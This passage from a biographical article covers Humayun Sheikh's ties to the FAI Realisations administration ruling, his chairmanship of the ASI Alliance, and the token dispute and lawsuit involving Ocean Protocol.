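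The phrase "shortly before" does not fit the company's filing history. The only charge listed up to February 2024 dates from 20 October 2022, 15 months before the administration and five months after Wonop sued. The filing list does not name the lender, so this charge may belong to someone else. Briggs may also have used the phrase loosely, since he was summarizing the background and only Wonop's barrister appeared at the hearing. The exact date may matter less than it seems, because the Insolvency Act 1986 lets administrators challenge some kinds of security that a connected person took up to two years before the insolvency.

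### The 2026 judgment

Wonop wanted to challenge the price, the structure of the sale and the competence of the administrators, Simon Jagger and Ben Woodthorpe, in agreeing to it. On 16 January 2026 it asked the High Court to replace them without releasing them from liability. The administration had only six days left to run, and events moved quickly:

- On 20 January, Jagger and Woodthorpe sent Companies House a notice that the company had nothing left to distribute. Once registered, such a notice normally leads to the company's dissolution three months later.
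- On 21 January, a High Court judge, Rajah, removed them and appointed Andrew Duncan and Steven Illes. He allowed the new administrators to do very little before a further hearing, and extended the administration to 19 March.
- On 26 January, Companies House registered the notice.

The old administrators knew that Wonop wanted them removed when they filed the notice, which makes the timing look bad, but their term was about to run out anyway. In a letter to the court, they said they had last heard from Wonop or its solicitors in April 2025 and had known of no complaint about their conduct. Rajah ordered Wonop to explain why it had waited so long.

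The letter also stated that the administration had achieved its purpose, citing the lowest of the three statutory aims, which is to pay secured or preferential creditors. When ReSolve announced the sale two years earlier, it had described it as "in the best interests of the creditors", wording that was not limited to those two groups.

Briggs had to decide whether the notice had ended the administration despite Rajah's orders. Wonop's barrister, Nathan Webb, argued that Parliament could not have intended to let administrators defeat an application for their removal by filing a form before the hearing. He also argued that they had no standing to file it.

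Briggs rejected both arguments on 23 February. Jagger and Woodthorpe were still in office when they filed the notice, so they had standing. By law, an administrator's appointment ends when Companies House registers such a notice, with no exception for when a court has just named a replacement. A court can replace an administrator, but it can't preserve the office once the law has ended it. Rajah had not meant to override the rule, because nobody had explained the notice's effect to him. The administration had therefore ended on 26 January.

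Wonop lost on a point of timing, and Briggs made no finding on whether the price was too low, whether the founder's security was valid or whether the administrators had done their job properly. Restructuring GlobalView's *When does an administration end* (2026), a law-firm commentary, suggests that a creditor in this position could ask the court to stop Companies House from registering the notice. Wonop had five days to make that request. Solicitors Journal's *Wonop ApS v FAI Realisations 2024 Ltd* advises creditors who want an administrator removed to watch the company's filings closely.

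The ruling seemed to leave Duncan and Illes with no administration to run. But *Appointment of Administrators* (2026), a notice published on 17 April in The Gazette, the UK's official public record, named them as the company's administrators from 26 January, the day the first administration ended. The notice contains no explanation of how they were appointed. A court may have made a new order and backdated it to avoid a gap, as English courts have occasionally done to repair defective appointments.

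The notice came nine days before the company was due to dissolve. If the new appointment is valid, Duncan and Illes can investigate the sale and the founder's security, provided someone pays for the work. Nobody seems to have appealed against Briggs's ruling, and it is unclear whether the company still exists.

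## Chairing the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance and the dispute with Ocean Protocol

Two months after the UK company entered administration, Sheikh helped to launch a much larger project, the ASI Alliance. On 27 March 2024 Fetch.ai and two other blockchain projects, SingularityNET and Ocean Protocol, announced that they would merge their tokens and work together toward superintelligence. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had founded SingularityNET as a marketplace for AI services, and Bruce Pon and Trent McConaghy had founded Ocean Protocol to let people share and sell data.

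The launch release, ITWeb Africa's *Fetch.ai, Ocean Protocol and SingularityNET Unite to Create Artificial Superintelligence Alliance* (2024), put the combined value of the three tokens at $7.6 billion. That figure counts every token that would ever exist at that day's prices, so it is a poor guide to how much money the projects had to spend.

### One token, three organizations

FET became the common token. Holders of SingularityNET's AGIX and Ocean's OCEAN could exchange them for FET at fixed rates of 433.35 FET per 1,000 AGIX and 433.23 FET per 1,000 OCEAN. The combined supply would be about 2.63 billion tokens. If everyone converted, the original FET would make up about 44% of it, former AGIX 33% and former OCEAN 23%.

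The projects approved the deal in different ways. Mayer Brown's *Three-Body Problem* (April 2024), a law firm's analysis, describes three votes by FET holders, one on the token merger and one on each partner. SingularityNET needed a supermajority of its holders, while Ocean approved the deal without a vote. Tsentsura's *What Caused the Fetch.ai-Ocean Protocol Dispute?* (2025) instead reports votes at all three projects. Mayer Brown's account is more detailed and matches the later lawsuit, in which the plaintiffs mention votes only by the FET and AGIX communities.

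Little else merged, and each project kept its own legal bodies, staff, leaders and treasury. A new Singapore body, Superintelligence Alliance Ltd, had a council of four: Sheikh as chairman, Goertzel as chief executive, and Ocean's two founders, Pon and McConaghy. Admitting a member or creating more tokens required approval from two-thirds of the council and a majority of token holders, then ratification by each project's foundation. If each council member had one vote, Pon and McConaghy could together block either step. Unlike a company's directors, the council had no fiduciary duty to put token holders' interests first.

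Mayer Brown compared the arrangement to a joint venture and warned that it guaranteed a shared token but no shared products.

The alliance planned the merger for 13 June 2024, then moved it to 15 July. In *Artificial Superintelligence Alliance Announces Revised Timeline for Token Merger* (2024), Sheikh attributed the delay to "necessary adjustments by our partners". According to The Block's *Ocean Protocol withdraws from AI token alliance with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET*, the promised ASI token was only FET under a new name, and most exchanges kept listing it as FET. Conversion was voluntary, though Mayer Brown had expected it to be mandatory. Holders who did nothing kept AGIX or OCEAN tokens that still worked, which later made it easier for Ocean to leave. CUDOS, a cloud-computing network, joined in September 2024.

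### Sheikh's role and his case for the alliance

Mayer Brown likens the council to a board of directors. By that comparison, Sheikh leads the body that oversees the alliance, and Goertzel runs the alliance itself. In practice their roles are less distinct, because both men also kept running their own projects and the voting rules Mayer Brown describes give the chairman no extra powers. When the merger was delayed in 2024, Sheikh spoke about the exchanges and Goertzel about combining the technology. This fits their backgrounds, since Goertzel has spent his career on AGI research and Sheikh has worked mostly in business.

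Sheikh's argument for the alliance extends his 2018 complaint that only companies with huge stores of data could use AI well. In the launch release, he said large technology companies dominated the conversation about AI and that "we are forging a different path". He said developers and users would deal with each other directly and "bypass the traditional gatekeepers of centralized authorities".

Sheikh told CoinDesk in 2024 that the biggest risk in AI was "non inclusion and corporate control". He said AI's biggest benefit was better "search and discovery", which is also what Fetch.ai sells. He said the most common misconception about AI was that "it's gonna solve everything".

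That is a modest view of AI for the chairman of a group named after superintelligence, and it fits his earlier view, from around 2021, that AGI was still far off. When asked about risk, he talked about who owns AI and who gets left out, but not about alignment, the problem of getting an AI to do what people intend, which wide ownership alone would not solve.

Goertzel offers a technical approach to safety in DL News' *SingularityNET CEO on the ASI Alliance and the future of decentralised AGI*. He argues that developers will be able to verify what a program on the alliance's planned blockchain will do before they run it, and that democratic controls will stop malicious changes. This could work well for a program that holds a payment until a package arrives, but it would help much less with a language model, because nobody can tell how one will behave by reading its code.

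The council's structure also fits poorly with Sheikh's worry about corporate control. Token holders could vote on a few major questions, but four founders and three foundations decided most others.

### The community tokens

The alliance split over tokens that Ocean had created before the alliance existed. In May 2023 Ocean created 719.1 million OCEAN, 51% of the supply, "for community incentives", a phrase that the ASI Alliance's *To the ASI & Ocean Communities* quotes from an Ocean technical note. Ocean put the tokens in a multisig, a wallet that requires several keyholders to approve any transfer. It described OceanDAO, which was to distribute community tokens, as a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), a body said to be run by token holders' votes and by code.

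On 27 June 2025, according to the lawsuit, Ocean created a Cayman Islands entity called Ocean Expeditions and then moved OceanDAO's assets into it. On 1 July the community wallet exchanged 661,218,319 OCEAN at the fixed rate:

661,218,319 × 0.433226 ≈ 286,456,967 FET

Tsentsura values this at about $191 million, or 67 cents per FET, but wrongly dates the conversion to 2024. This wallet supplied nearly 58% of all the OCEAN converted during the merger.

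Tsentsura reports that the blockchain analytics firm Bubblemaps traced most of this FET, about 270 million, to the exchange Binance and to firms that handle large private trades. The plaintiffs say that Ocean sold about 263 million, more than 10% of all FET in circulation. The transfers are consistent with selling, but Bubblemaps said it could not confirm any sale, because a blockchain does not show what owners do with their tokens once they reach an exchange.

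Sheikh put the sales at more than $100 million, while Ocean has said, according to the ASI Alliance, that Ocean Expeditions raised about $22.4 million. The lower figure works out to less than 9 cents for each of the 263 million tokens, although FET still traded at about 26 cents in late October. Either much of the FET had not been sold, or the $22.4 million covers only some of the sales.

### The exit and the public quarrel

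Ocean Protocol Foundation left the alliance on 9 October 2025. It said it had secured its own funding and would use part of the profits from companies built on its technology to buy and destroy OCEAN tokens. The alliance responded politely at first, posting that "transitions are natural", and The Block reported that FET fell only 3.8%.

The next day Sheikh complained that Ocean had left "without any prior warning or discussion". In *From the Board of Directors of Superintelligence Alliance LTD*, the ASI Alliance's board alleged an apparent breach of Ocean's contracts with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET. The board suspended the bridge that converted OCEAN into FET and took legal advice on whether token holders could decide what to do with 110 million FET set aside for conversions, including whether to destroy it.

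According to *Ocean Protocol Denies Token Theft Allegations as ASI Alliance Rift Deepens* (Okoth, 2025), Ocean replied that Fetch.ai still owed the bridge 110.9 million FET. That would be enough to convert about 256 million of the roughly 270 million OCEAN that remained unconverted. The suspension therefore affected holders who had not yet converted their tokens, most of whom presumably had no say in Ocean's exit.

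Ocean also had a grievance from before the exit. Hayes reports its claim that Fetch.ai pressed it to convert all its treasury tokens into FET, and that it refused because OceanDAO's treasury belonged to an independent third party. Ocean also called the alliance's governance "administratively heavy, slow". Hayes gives this account second-hand and adds that Fetch.ai and SingularityNET dispute it. The claimed refusal is puzzling because the community wallet did convert its tokens in July. Perhaps the foundation refused to order the conversion and the keyholders later chose to do it. If Fetch.ai did want the tokens converted, its complaint can only really be about what happened to the FET afterward.

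In a public post on 15 October, collected by Bubblemaps (2025), Sheikh wrote that if a stand-alone project had done this, "it would be classed as a rug pull", a scheme in which insiders take investors' money and abandon the project. He added that this was only his opinion. On 21 October he offered $250,000 to anyone who could identify OceanDAO's signatories and their ties to the foundation, and he promised to fund class actions in three or more jurisdictions. Two days later, in a post to Pon quoted by Yellow, he said he felt the community tokens had been taken "unethically and unlawfully".

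In mid-October Ocean Protocol said its treasury was "safe, intact". It also said it had offered to waive confidentiality over an adjudicator's recent findings, but that Sheikh had refused. This suggests that Ocean expected the findings to help its case, though they remain secret and Sheikh may have had other reasons for refusing. On 21 October a blockchain-tracking account reported that a wallet linked to Ocean had just sent another 16 million FET, worth $4.2 million, to Binance.

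A settlement briefly looked close. "The offer is simple: give my community back the tokens," Sheikh said in an online discussion on 24 October, promising to drop every legal claim and pay the legal costs of the return. GeoStaking, a company that helps run Fetch.ai's network, was mediating and said Ocean was willing to return the tokens once it received a written proposal. The news outlet Cointelegraph went further and posted that Ocean "will return" about $120 million in FET. Three days later, Ocean said in a statement that the tokens belonged to Ocean Expeditions and that the alliance had no claim to them.

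### Control, promises and the price of FET

Ocean argues that the foundation signed the merger agreement but OceanDAO and Ocean Expeditions did not, so the foundation could not legally promise tokens that belonged to someone else. The foundation has called Sheikh's allegations "false, misleading, and libelous".

Pon's role is the weak point in the claim that Ocean Expeditions was independent. He led Ocean Protocol and, according to the alliance, Ocean itself said he was also the sole director of Ocean Expeditions and one of several people who held the keys to its wallets. Separate companies can share a director, but that hardly shows that a community was in charge. The ASI Alliance asked Ocean who had chosen the keyholders and whether token holders had voted for the conversion or the sales. A record of such a vote would greatly help Ocean's case. Without one, Ocean Expeditions may have been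 independent in little more than legal name.

The 2023 technical note and the alliance's April 2024 vision paper both support Sheikh's position on what Ocean promised, at least in spirit. The vision paper said that around 700 million OCEAN were designed for community incentives and would still serve that purpose after the merger. But the paper may not be a binding contract, and each project was supposed to keep control of its own treasury. Ocean could also argue that selling tokens is a normal way to pay for community programs.

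Ocean's current rewards are small, though, compared with the $22.4 million that Ocean Expeditions reportedly raised. According to Coin Bureau's *Ocean Protocol Review 2026* (2026), Ocean's active reward program pays out 500 USDC, a dollar stablecoin, each week, or about $26,000 a year. Ocean may be spending more on its community in other ways.

Tsentsura points out that FET fell 93% from its peak, while two similar AI tokens, Render and Bittensor, fell by about 63% and 50%. This suggests a problem specific to FET, but most of the fall came before the disputed conversion. FET peaked at $3.47 in March 2024. By 1 July 2025 it had lost 81% and stood at 67 cents, and Ocean's community wallet had not yet converted anything. The sales can only have contributed to the later fall from 67 to 26 cents, which also has other possible causes, including the public quarrel.

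Selling a tenth of the circulating supply within a few months would probably lower any token's price. Community members might also have sold tokens they received as rewards, but most likely over years.

### The New York lawsuit

On 4 November 2025 Fetch Compute, Fetch.ai's US company, and three token holders filed a proposed class action in federal court in Manhattan (case 1:25-cv-9210). CryptoSlate's *Crypto’s flagship AI project fractures* lists the defendants as the Ocean foundation, Ocean Expeditions, OceanDAO, Pon, McConaghy and a third co-founder, Christina Pon. The claims include fraud, conspiracy and breach of contract. The plaintiffs also rely on promissory estoppel, which lets a court enforce a promise that others reasonably relied on, even without a contract. That could matter if the vision paper turns out not to be a contract. The plaintiffs want damages and any profits from the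 sales.

Preston Byrne, the foundation's lawyer, called the suit "very strange" and said it seemed "designed for consumption on social media". Goertzel told CryptoSlate that he had been "very unpleasantly surprised" by some of Ocean's actions but preferred to leave the legal questions to lawyers. CryptoSlate does not name SingularityNET among the plaintiffs, although the alliance's board had alleged that Ocean also breached its obligations to SingularityNET.

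The defense has so far focused on jurisdiction. According to Law360, Ocean's co-founders and an associated organization asked the court to dismiss the case on 25 February 2026, arguing that a New York court has no jurisdiction over defendants in Romania and Germany or over a decentralized organization. Who controls the organization may matter here too, since US courts have treated a DAO as an ordinary association when they could identify the people running it.

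Law360 listed no further coverage of the case as of late May 2026, and it is unclear whether the judge, Dale Ho, has ruled since. A dismissal for lack of jurisdiction would not decide who owned the tokens, and the plaintiffs could sue again in another country.

### The alliance in 2026

The alliance now consists of Fetch.ai, SingularityNET and CUDOS. In April 2026 the ASI Alliance's *Team* still listed Sheikh as chairman and Goertzel as chief executive. The leadership team also included Matt Hawkins of CUDOS and Janet Adams, SingularityNET's chief operating officer.

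Ocean has carried on alone, with little business so far. As of September 2026, its computing network had earned about $36,500 since a trial launch that March, and its data marketplace showed 32 items and 14 orders. Coin Bureau still described the bridge to FET as suspended. Ocean no longer intends OCEAN to be used for payments, rewards or voting.

The remaining members' products are still largely separate. Fetch.ai's *Search and Discover* promoted ASI:One, Agentverse and Fetch Business in late November 2026. CUDOS supplies computing power through ASI:Cloud, and SingularityNET is developing the MeTTa programming language and Hyperon, a set of tools for building AGI.

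ASI:Chain, a new blockchain, is the main attempt to join these efforts. Goertzel told DL News that programs on an ordinary blockchain mostly update stored records, while a program written in MeTTa could search a body of knowledge, compare several plans and commit to one. The network would split into sections that work in parallel, each with its own method of agreeing on records, so that large numbers of agents could use it at once. In July 2026, two years after the token merger, Hayes reported that ASI:Chain was still a trial network for developers, with a public test and the full launch yet to come.

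At the alliance's launch, Pon called the merged token "the native currency for the machine economy". Goertzel now expects one of ASI:Chain's first practical uses to be agents buying computing power and memory with stablecoins.
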